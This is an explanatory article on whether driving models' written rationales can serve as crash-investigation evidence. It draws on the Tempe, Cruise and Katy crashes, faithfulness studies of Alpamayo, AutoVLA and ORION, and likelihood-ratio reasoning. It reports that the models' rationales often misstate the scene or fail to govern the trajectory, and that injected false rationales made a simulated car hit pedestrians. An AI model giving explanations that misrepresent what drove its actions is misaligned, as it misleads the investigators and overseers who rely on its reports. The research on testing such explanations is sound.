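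Crash investigators look for more than the reason for a vehicle's manoeuvre. After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The driving system had no information about either of these factors, so even a perfectly faithful rationale would have left them out.

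### Cruise, 2023: an account with the dragging left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day, but omitted the dragging from both the written narrative it filed that afternoon and its ten-day report. NHTSA had footage of the dragging for a month before Cruise corrected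 the report on November 3.

By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because of the omission, as the company acknowledged in a statement. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

The omission hid the part of the crash that revealed most about the automated system. The other driver caused the first impact, but the Cruise car's own software made it move again. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian before hitting her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The software then classified the collision as a side impact, so it responded by pulling over. After she fell, most of her body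 was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light (Carrier Management, 2024).

Outside researchers have had to rely on what Cruise released. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based an analysis of the crash mainly on two reports that Cruise commissioned. One is a law firm's account of who knew what and when, and the other is Exponent's technical report, which is public only in redacted form.

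If the car had generated the rationale "pull over after a side collision", it would have failed a test of scene accuracy, because there was no side collision. But if the rationale faithfully reflected the software's reasoning, it would have pointed investigators to the fault on the first day. A rationale that misdescribes the road may repeat the error that caused the crash, so investigators should look for the same error elsewhere, such as in the log of how the software classified the impact, rather than discard the rationale as inaccurate.

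### Katy, 2026: who was controlling the speed?

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Four days after the crash, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy wrote in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph.

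NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, supports Tesla on the main point. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, but data from the car showed the accelerator at 100% and a speed above 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver's statement was therefore true, but it didn't establish whether the driver or the system was controlling the speed.

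Covering Katy, a local news site, wrote that the findings "independently corroborate" what Tesla had released. Security cameras also captured the car's speed and path, but the pedal position comes from the car's own data. Tesla is a party to the investigation, and the preliminary report doesn't specify who decoded the data, so the check on the pedal position may be less independent than the quote suggests. The pedal reading also doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

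Investigators have to establish who or what was in control before they compare a rationale with what the car did. A driving model might generate "slow down for the junction" while the driver presses the accelerator and the car speeds up. This would look like a failure of action consistency, even if the model's planned trajectory matched its rationale exactly.

### What NHTSA asks for

The Katy crash is one of 46 special crash investigations that NHTSA has opened into Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade. The Associated Press also describes two broader investigations. One began in 2024, after crashes in which the software didn't warn drivers to take over in fog and similar conditions. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an "engineering analysis", a step that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The other, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using the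 technology reportedly broke traffic laws.

In defect investigations like these, the agency looks for a pattern. One rationale would prove little about 58 incidents, but a full set could help staff sort them. If several cars ran red lights and generated "proceed, the light is green", engineers would first examine how the system reads signals. If the rationales mentioned the red light but the cars went anyway, engineers would first examine the link between the rationale and the trajectory.

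NHTSA's consent order with Cruise is an example of how the agency monitors a company over time. Cruise had to report regularly on how many vehicles it operated, how far they drove, material software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. These reports could show that a car had broken a traffic law and which software updates came before the violation, but the order didn't require the system's reason for each manoeuvre. NHTSA's power to demand answers to specific questions is broad enough that it could request any rationales a manufacturer had stored.

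### Where a rationale would rank

The three cases suggest a rough order of trust, with the most reliable evidence at the top:

| Evidence | What it established | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Logs confirmed by another device or a camera | Speed in Tempe and Katy | Covers the car's motion, not its reasons |
| Video | The dragging in San Francisco, the car's path in Katy | Made the road in Tempe look darker than it was |
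| Logs with no outside check | Classifications in Tempe, pedal position in Katy | Investigators may depend on the manufacturer to read them |
| Statements by people involved | Where to look next | The Tempe operator's account of her phone and tablet was wrong |
| Company narratives | The basic facts, within a day | Cruise left out the dragging |

Video could rank above or below an unconfirmed log as evidence, depending on the question. Video is better evidence of where a pedestrian stood, but only a log can show how the software classified her. The value of either depends most on whether someone with no stake in the outcome can check it.

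Neither the Tempe timeline nor the Katy preliminary report contains a sentence generated by a driving model, so where rationales belong in this order is a matter of judgement. A rationale that the car stored before the crash is like a log entry in that it can prove the model generated those words at that moment. As an explanation, however, it belongs with the statements by people involved, because it may be right about the action and wrong about the reason, as the Tempe operator was.

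A model's driving rationale has some advantages over a driver's statement. The model generated it before anyone knew there would be a crash, so it can't be an excuse made up afterwards. Investigators can also run the model again with altered inputs, which they can't do with a driver. However, a driver can answer follow-up questions from memory, while a model questioned later only generates new text.

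A rationale that a manufacturer obtains after the crash should rank lower, alongside company narratives. The manufacturer would choose the model version and the wording of the question. If the model's outputs vary from run to run, the manufacturer could also choose which answer to submit. Cruise's reports to NHTSA were misleading because of what they omitted, and a manufacturer could likewise mislead by submitting only one favourable rationale out of twenty.

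### From a lead to a finding

NTSB's *The Investigative Process* divides an investigation into a decision to launch, fact gathering, analysis, a final report and follow-up on recommendations, with some overlap. A rationale could add different things at different stages. In the earlier example, a car detects a pedestrian at a crosswalk 3.5 seconds before impact and holds its speed for another 2.5 seconds. Its stored rationale reads "keep speed since the pedestrian is yielding".

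An agency deciding whether to investigate can treat the sentence the car generated as a lead. A death is serious enough to investigate without it, so the sentence adds little in those cases. It would be more useful to NHTSA staff screening minor incidents, who could search for other cars that generated similar sentences before nearly hitting someone.

During fact gathering, investigators can record in the timeline that the model generated the text "keep speed since the pedestrian is yielding." Writing "The system judged that the pedestrian was yielding" would be an interpretation. The Tempe timeline could list "bicycle" as the system's classification because the path predictor used that label, but investigators can't assume that a system used a phrase in a rationale to decide how to drive. The manufacturer, as a party to the investigation, could verify that the text was authentic, but that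 wouldn't establish that it correctly explained the cause.

During the analysis, investigators can treat the rationale as a hypothesis to test. They could replay the recorded images through the same model version, first unchanged and then edited so that the pedestrian is clearly walking into the car's path. If the model's plan depended on her yielding, it should slow the car in the edited version. If the plan maintains speed in both versions, the stated reason probably did not control the car, though an unrealistic edit could also produce that result.

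Experiments like this have some precedent. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB (2021) took a car of the same type to the site to find out which parts of Autopilot could have been on. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control would engage on that stretch of road, but Autosteer wasn't available.

In the Tempe case, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which was off during the trip, would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Assuming ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

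Uber's simulation is good evidence that the newer software would have prevented the crash, but weaker evidence about which fault caused it, because the new version contained several changes. A test of a rationale has to change only one thing at a time. Investigators would probably depend on the manufacturer to run the test, because it has the model and the computers, just as the NTSB depended on Uber and Volvo for their simulations. To keep the analysis independent of the company, NTSB staff would need to choose the changes themselves and see every output, including any that don't fit the rationale.

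Investigators would need to run such tests before the final report could include a finding that the system kept its speed because it expected the pedestrian to yield. The finding would be based on the tests, which the rationale had prompted. If the tests contradicted the rationale, the report could still note that the software had generated a misleading explanation, which matters if engineers or safety operators rely on such text. The NTSB could then recommend changes to the model, its explanations or both.

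All of this requires the version of the model that was driving. The NTSB tries to finish its investigations within 12 to 24 months, but Uber was back on public roads with substantially changed software nine months after the Tempe crash. Unless the manufacturer deliberately keeps the old version, investigators may no longer be able to test the rationale, even if they can still read it.

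## How often do rationales match what the model saw and did?

Researchers already replay recorded images through a driving model, change one thing and compare the outputs, which is the kind of test an investigator would need. They can do this with Alpamayo, AutoVLA and ORION because the developers released the trained models. The scenes come from ordinary drives and simulators, so the results don't cover real crashes. They also don't cover the smaller student models that NVIDIA expects carmakers to install.

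### Scene accuracy

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 clips from NVIDIA's public driving dataset, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). A program then searched the 300 rationales for keywords covering ten kinds of object and ten kinds of action, and checked the objects against automatic labels of the vehicles and people near the car.

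Their main result is an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%, which they describe as the rationale matching the scene less than half the time. But this score is the average of an object score (35.3%) and an action score (49.6%), so half of it measures whether the rationale matches the trajectory, not the scene. The object score also drops whenever a rationale leaves out a labelled object nearby, although NVIDIA trained the model to name only what is relevant to the decision. The labels cover vehicles and people but not traffic lights, so they can't be used to confirm a correct mention of a red light.

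The rationales were fairly reliable about what they did mention. When one named a lead vehicle, the labels confirmed it 98.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for crossing traffic. The researchers counted 25 invented objects in the 282 outputs that had labelled obstacles to check against, a rate of 8.9%.

The most alarming figure from Mayumu and colleagues is 94 missed pedestrians, which they describe as a third of pedestrian-relevant scenes. But 94 is a third of all 282 outputs, which come from at most 100 scenes, so one pedestrian can count three times. The study counted pedestrians as relevant if they were within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which includes people on the pavement behind it. Some of the 94 may have been people the car needed to slow down for, but the study doesn't separate them from people the model had no reason to mention.

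A simulator makes omissions easier to judge, because researchers can put a single important object on the road. Nguyen and colleagues did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Three language models labelled each rationale by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 samples. With a pedestrian standing or walking in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's rationales mentioned the pedestrian 76% of the time and ORION's 25%. Every driving model mentioned a stopped car blocking the lane at least 99% of the time. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION gave the right colour in 54% of the rationales that mentioned the light, and Alpamayo 1.5 in 87%.

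Unlike ORION, Alpamayo was not trained on CARLA images, so it would probably do better on real video. The omission of the pedestrian from its rationales doesn't show that it failed to detect the pedestrian. In related trials, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the pedestrian every time the researchers left its rationale unchanged.

### Action consistency

Checking action consistency requires only the rationale and the trajectory from the same run, not labels of the road, so it can be done while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies checking during driving.

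Mayumu and colleagues give Alpamayo-R1 a mean consistency of 48.3% and rate 53.3% of its outputs as low. These figures are hard to reconcile with their breakdown by action, in which every listed action scores above the mean. The trajectory matched 62.1% of rationales that said to stop, 69.0% of those that said to slow down, and all of those that said to keep the lane or nudge sideways. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, but rationales in which the program found no action to check may have scored low by default.

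In the remaining 37.9% of stop cases, the car was still moving at the end of the planned trajectory. Some of these may be ordinary stops that the 6.4-second plan was too short to include. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when the plan ends. That is above the test's limit of 0.5 m/s, so the case fails even though the car is about to stop. The short plan can't explain every failure, because 31% of the "slow down" rationales also failed, and their test didn't require a full stop.

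Manalu and colleagues checked direction instead of speed, comparing every rationale that specified left or right with the side on which the trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated drives. On NVIDIA's dataset, Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance.

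But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small nudge. At 50 km/h a car covers 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 8 metres to the right of the line it was initially pointing along. If it moves a metre to the left within its lane to clear some cones, it still ends up 7 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. The endpoint would also miss a move around a parked van if the car returned to its lane within the 6.4 seconds. The median gap between the endpoints of left and right trajectories was about 7 metres for AutoVLA and one centimetre for Alpamayo 1.5. AutoVLA's larger gap suggests that many of its statements were about real turns.

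Mayumu and colleagues' perfect score for nudges is inconclusive because they define what counts as stopping, slowing and turning but give no condition that a nudge could fail. A fairer test would measure sideways movement relative to the centre of the lane. Manalu and colleagues inspected individual cases and found some in which Alpamayo 1.5's rationale and trajectory plainly disagreed. Contradictions therefore do occur, but it is still unclear how often, and 84 out of 155 is probably too high.

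In the CARLA simulator, Nguyen and colleagues compared the speed change each rationale called for with the one the car planned, interpreting ambiguous phrases in the model's favour. ORION's rationales matched 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's matched almost always when a pedestrian stood in its lane, but only 47% of the time within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, and 13% of the time when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking the lane. The researchers attributed the low match rates at close range to the car having braked early, so that it was already crawling while the rationale still called for slowing down.

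ORION's rationales had very little to do with how it drove, even though it looks like the most trustworthy model of the group on this measure.

### Faithfulness: editing the rationale

A trajectory can match a rationale perfectly without depending on it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue this formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, treating a rationale as a chain that runs from the scene to a description, a justification, a decision and finally a trajectory. If each link produces the next, the links must agree. A contradiction therefore rules out faithfulness, but agreement doesn't prove it, because the model may compute the trajectory without using the text. They also had an annotator compare 200 pairs of Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the rationale stayed the same or got worse.

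Manalu and colleagues tested whether the rationale affects the trajectory by changing only the text, using four models and up to 799 scenes. They deleted the rationale, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapped in a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision (for instance, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or negated the decision with a fixed template. Each model then computed a new trajectory from the edited text and the original images.

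Any change of wording might disturb a model a little, so they also paraphrased each rationale without changing its meaning and subtracted that effect:

effect of an edit = (shift caused by the edit) − (shift caused by a paraphrase)

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new trajectories. For scale, they measured how far each trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. These are their results on NVIDIA's dataset, in metres:

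| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rationale | 0.67 | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewritten decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negated decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank cameras (for scale) | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA needs some text in the rationale slot but is much less sensitive to the text's meaning. This is surprising, since its design seemed the most likely to make the rationale part of the decision. ORION, which Manalu and colleagues tested on DriveLM, followed a similar pattern, and telling it to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning. Its largest response, to the rewritten decision, was 19.46% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

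Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, but whether a fifth is small depends on what it is compared with. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the lane markings, and no single sentence should matter that much. A false rationale also contradicts the images, so a safe model should resist it to some extent.

In Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the rationale changed the trajectory no more than rewording it did, but a wrong rationale moved the trajectory by about half a metre. This is probably because the model's own rationale mostly repeats what the action expert can already get from the images, so deleting it removes little information, while a wrong rationale adds new information.

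Other experiments fit this reading. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) blocked the trajectory decoder's access to the rationale in Alpamayo 1.5 and the later Alpamayo 2, and driving scores improved slightly. A second experiment made the rationales more random but left trajectory decoding unchanged. Agreement between rationale and trajectory fell much more than driving quality.

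For the older Alpamayo-R1, the rationale seems to help a little. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found that suppressing it raised the average distance from the human driver's path from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. The effect was largest in lane changes. They did this by cutting the model's text off after one token, and they acknowledge that this changes more than the reasoning. Manalu and colleagues also found that deleting the rationale shifted Alpamayo-R1 more than Alpamayo 1.5.

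Song and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that driving rationales are a by-product of training and do not cause the plan. They trained their own models with different inputs left out. Leaving out the rationale barely changed the planning scores, but leaving out the text about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model's trajectory depends on its rationale, which is the question in a crash investigation. Their own edits suggest that the hypothesis fits ORION and AutoVLA better than Alpamayo 1.5.

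### What a false rationale can make a car do

Nguyen and colleagues let the edited model keep driving so that small effects could add up. They first checked their method by cutting out each model's own rationale and pasting it back in, which left the predicted trajectories exactly the same. Then they put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty simulated road and inserted text about a car ahead at every step. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than in the undisturbed runs. With text about a pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less.

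A harsher trial combined an obstacle in the simulation with inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

This is the best evidence that a rationale can steer a car. The text had the most influence where the visual evidence was faint. Nguyen and colleagues caution that CARLA's unfamiliar images probably weakened the model's vision, so the effects should be smaller on real roads. Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same direction but three to five times more weakly, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received.

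Tests with ORION showed an effect unrelated to the text's meaning. Pasting one of ORION's own rationales that had led to braking into other moments of the drive shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. Pasting in the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Of the handwritten texts, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

*CausalDriveBench* reports contrary evidence for Alpamayo 1.5, from a single scene. Replacing the model's rationale with texts prescribing incompatible manoeuvres didn't change its trajectory. The images in that scene may have left little doubt about what to do, as with the stopped car in CARLA.

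### Faithfulness: changing the scene

An investigator mainly wants to know whether the rationale reports the right cause. To test that, researchers have to edit the scene instead of the text.

Manalu and colleagues erased the object each model named as important, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera view. They checked the erasures by hand and were left with 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Then they ran each model again from the start.

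The new rationales no longer cited the erased object. This is encouraging, because a model that wrote stock phrases would have kept mentioning erased objects. But the trajectory didn't always change to match the new rationale. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first nudged right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the model wrote a rationale for nudging left, citing a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed roughly where it was.

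Omitting an erased object from the rationale is also the easier half of the test, because any system that describes what is visible would do it, whether or not the object had affected the driving. Manalu and colleagues don't report a more useful figure, how often the manoeuvre disappeared along with the object that supposedly caused it.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how objects in a scene affected the model's trajectory, but not its rationales. They erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes, making about 3,000 edited images, and recorded how far Alpamayo-R1's average trajectory moved. The most influential object was a car in 37% of scenes, a person in 23% and a traffic light in 20%, which is roughly what one would hope, although in one scene it was a tennis racket.

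When the experiment was repeated with three random seeds, the rankings changed a great deal, and only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there across the seeds. If the most influential object depends on the seed, the true cause of a manoeuvre may be hard to identify even with full access to the model, and "slow down for the pedestrian" may be too simple an explanation. The test conditions probably made the rankings less stable, because the model had only a single still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked, whereas it normally uses several cameras over time.

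### When the images get worse

The most favourable result comes from Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who both work at NVIDIA. They took 1,996 recorded drives and degraded the images in eight ways, with four levels of noise, two of fog, and darker and brighter exposure. They kept the random seed fixed, so any difference in Alpamayo-R1's output came from the images. The rationale stayed the same, word for word, in two-thirds of the 15,968 comparisons. The trajectory moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the rationale stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed.

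Those distances are larger than the typical shift at any one point because the formula squares the differences at all 64 points of the trajectory, adds them up and takes the square root. Dividing both distances by the square root of 64 gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres when the rationale changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't, and leaves their ratio unchanged.

A change in the rationale was therefore a good warning that the trajectory had changed too. 83% of changed rationales came with a large shift, defined as a trajectory moving by more than 5 metres on the study's measure. An unchanged rationale was a less reliable sign that the trajectory had stayed the same, because the rationale was identical in 35% of large shifts. Nearly 99% of the wording changes were substantive, altering an action or an object. In one case, a rationale about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead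 changed to one saying that nothing needed attention.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that the link between the text and the trajectory is correlational. Fog could affect each separately, through the image features they share. The link is still useful to an investigator because it shows that the two tend to respond to the same evidence, though not necessarily to the same object. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the rationales sounded equally confident on clean and degraded images, so an investigator can't tell from the tone that an image was badly degraded.

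Mayumu and colleagues ran a similar test with blur and a partly covered front camera. The rationale and the trajectory both changed in 83.4% of 265 runs, and only the trajectory changed (a "silent failure") in 14.3%. The first figure is hard to interpret because the rationale also varied in 88 of their 100 clips when they changed only the random seed, and they report no control that separates the effect of blur from ordinary randomness. For the same reason, an investigator who reruns the model with a different seed may well get a different explanation.

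### Explanations given on request

Rationales that models produce afterwards, in answer to questions about the footage, have done worse in testing. *CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect, covering objects that were affecting the car, might soon affect it, or were irrelevant. A typical question was whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on that family of models, scored 36.9%. Answers the marking program couldn't read counted as wrong, so formatting may explain part of that low score.

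Across the 13 models, skill at these questions was almost uncorrelated with skill at predicting the human driver's path (r = −0.1). A manufacturer therefore can't cite a car's good driving as evidence that the model's answers about causes are right.

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model about an image, extract the visual details that its explanation relies on, edit those details and ask again. For example, if the model said the car should stop because the light is red, they turn the light green. The model passes if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited image. It may keep its old answer if other evidence still supports it, but it can't still cite the red light.

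Ding and colleagues tried this on 80 DriveLM questions with six general-purpose models that answer questions but don't drive. Scores ran from 0.47 to 0.65 out of 1, so even the best models failed about a third of the time. With so few questions, the margin of error is more than 0.1 either way, so the order of the models means little. A language model did the marking. In the 88 cases from the wider benchmark where two human markers agreed with each other, it agreed with them 94% of the time. But using a different language model as marker lowered one model's score on the whole benchmark from 0.61 to 0.53, so an assessor who receives a score like this would need to know which marker produced it. Ding and colleagues add that a pass shows only that their edits exposed no inconsistency, not that the explanation reflects how the model works internally.

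### The wider dispute about written reasoning

These studies belong to a larger argument about chain-of-thought, the reasoning that language models write out before an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that such text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes supporting experiments, in which models did just as well when incorrect reasoning or strings of dots replaced sensible steps. Researchers often test reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt, and call the reasoning unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the text never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses omission with misreporting, since any short text must omit most of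 a large computation. In some models, other tests judged more than half of the flagged examples faithful. The objection applies especially to Alpamayo's rationales, which are a single sentence long, so a pedestrian left out of one doesn't necessarily make it a false explanation. The objection doesn't defend a rationale that names the wrong cause. The influence of written reasoning may also depend on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), one type of error planted in the reasoning carried through to the answer 16 times as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. If driving models behave the same way, their rationales would matter most in unusual situations, and tests on ordinary drives would underestimate their influence.

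## How far should a rationale move an investigator's conclusion?

A rationale that is only sometimes right about the cause of a manoeuvre can still be useful evidence. How useful it is depends on how often the model would have generated the same words if the cause had been different. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. Evidence with a ratio of 1 fits both explanations equally well, so it shouldn't change an investigator's conclusion.

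Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% chance is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the investigator's view before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the view after it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of blood at a crime scene that matches a suspect's. The real source would certainly match, and anyone else has a 5% chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If the suspect had a 1% chance of being the source before the match was considered, the prior odds are 1/99 and the posterior odds are 20/99, which is a probability of 17%. Inferring from the 5% figure that the suspect is 95% likely to be the source is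 a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Which way did the car mean to go?

Suppose an investigator has the rationale "nudge left" and wants to know whether the planned trajectory went left or right. If the model states the correct direction a fraction h of the time, whichever way the trajectory goes, it generates "left" with probability h when the trajectory goes left and 1 − h when it goes right. The likelihood ratio is therefore h/(1 − h). The counts that Manalu and colleagues published give these values:

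| Model and dataset | Trajectory matched the stated direction | h | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 12.5 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's dataset | 66 of 74 | 89% | 8.3 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's dataset | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's dataset | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.85 |

An investigator who thought "left" was 50% likely would move to 93% after reading AutoVLA's "left" in a DriveLM scene. Alpamayo 1.5's "left" would move the same investigator to 46%. With only 155 scenes, Alpamayo's true likelihood ratio could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2, so the slight drop below 50% is not reliable evidence for "right". The endpoint test also misclassifies small nudges on bends, so Alpamayo's real ratio may be better.

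The formula assumes symmetry between left and right. Manalu and colleagues counted how often the trajectory matched a given statement, but the ratio depends on how often the model makes the statement given the trajectory. These two rates agree if left and right are about equally common and the model is equally reliable on both. Suppose a model always writes "left" and is tested on roads where 90% of trajectories end on the left. Its statements would match 90% of the time, so the formula would give a ratio of 9. The true ratio is 1, because the model would have written "left" whichever way the trajectory went. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories ended about 7 metres apart, so it isn't such a model, but an assessor should still ask for separate counts for left and right.

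The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for forensic scientists in England and Wales, describes such ratios in words. Evidence with a ratio between about 1 and 3 does not help to decide between the explanations. Evidence with a ratio from 3 to 10 is "slightly more probable" under the favoured explanation, and from 10 to 100 it is "more probable". AutoVLA's ratio is above or below 10, depending on the dataset.

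Even a ratio of 12.5 adds little here, because recorders already show which way the car went. If the images and steering data have made an investigator 99.9% sure that it went left, the rationale raises that to 99.99%. The cause of the manoeuvre is much less certain, so a rationale can shift an investigator's view of it more.

### Why did it brake?

Measuring a ratio for causes would require many scenes in which researchers had established what made the car brake. The studies described so far don't provide such a set, so the rates in this example are assumptions. A car brakes near a crosswalk with a pedestrian in view and a slower car ahead. Before reading the rationale, investigators think there is a 30% chance that the pedestrian caused the braking. The model mentions the pedestrian 60% of the time when she is the cause and 20% of the time when she isn't. In 100 such cases, the counts would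 be:

| | She caused the braking | Something else did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions her | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Rationale doesn't mention her | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

She was the cause in 18 of the 32 cases with a mention, so a mention raises the probability that she was the cause from 30% to about 56%. She was the cause in 12 of the 68 cases without one, so the absence of a mention lowers the probability to about 18%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers, with a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3 for a mention and 40/80 = 0.5 for no mention. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio of 3 is on the border between no help and slight support.

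The 56% is close to the 60% in the assumptions only by coincidence. If the investigators had started at 10%, the same mention would have raised their estimate only to 25%.

The 20% matters more than the 60%. A model that mentioned the pedestrian every time she was the cause would have a ratio of only 5, but one that cut its false mentions to 5% would have a ratio of 12. Since nobody knows the right figures, it makes sense to try several, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. Keeping the 60% fixed, a mention has these effects:

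| Mentions when she isn't the cause | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 57% | 84% | 95% |
| 20% | 3 | 25% | 56% | 82% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 34% | 64% |

The case in the bottom row is a real possibility. In simulation, Alpamayo 1.5's rationales mentioned a pedestrian in its lane 76% of the time when one was present, but that rate doesn't measure how often the pedestrian caused the braking. If a model's rationales mention most of the pedestrians it detects, they will also mention many who did not affect its driving.

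The explanations also need careful wording. The Regulator's guidance requires them to be mutually exclusive, but a pedestrian and a slower car can both contribute to the same braking. An investigator could ask instead whether the car would have braked if the pedestrian hadn't been there, which has a yes-or-no answer. But when either hazard alone would have been enough, the answer is yes, which implies that the pedestrian had no effect.

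Statisticians disagree about who should calculate the likelihood ratio. The Regulator prefers experts to report a number when they have enough data. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) objects that Bayesian theory doesn't support an expert supplying a ratio for someone else to use, because the ratio is personal to whoever makes the decision. The objection has some force in crash investigations, where the experts on a model usually work for its manufacturer. Those experts could instead report the counts and test conditions and let investigators calculate their own ratio.

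### What breaks the sum

An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if the two are independent given the explanation being considered. A well-known failure to check this occurred in the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died. A paediatrician put the chance of one natural cot death in such a family at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million, although genes or surroundings could make both deaths more likely. The court convicted Clark, and an appeal later reversed the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If one camera records a passer-by who resembles the suspect, the other will probably record the same person, so the second recording adds very little evidence.

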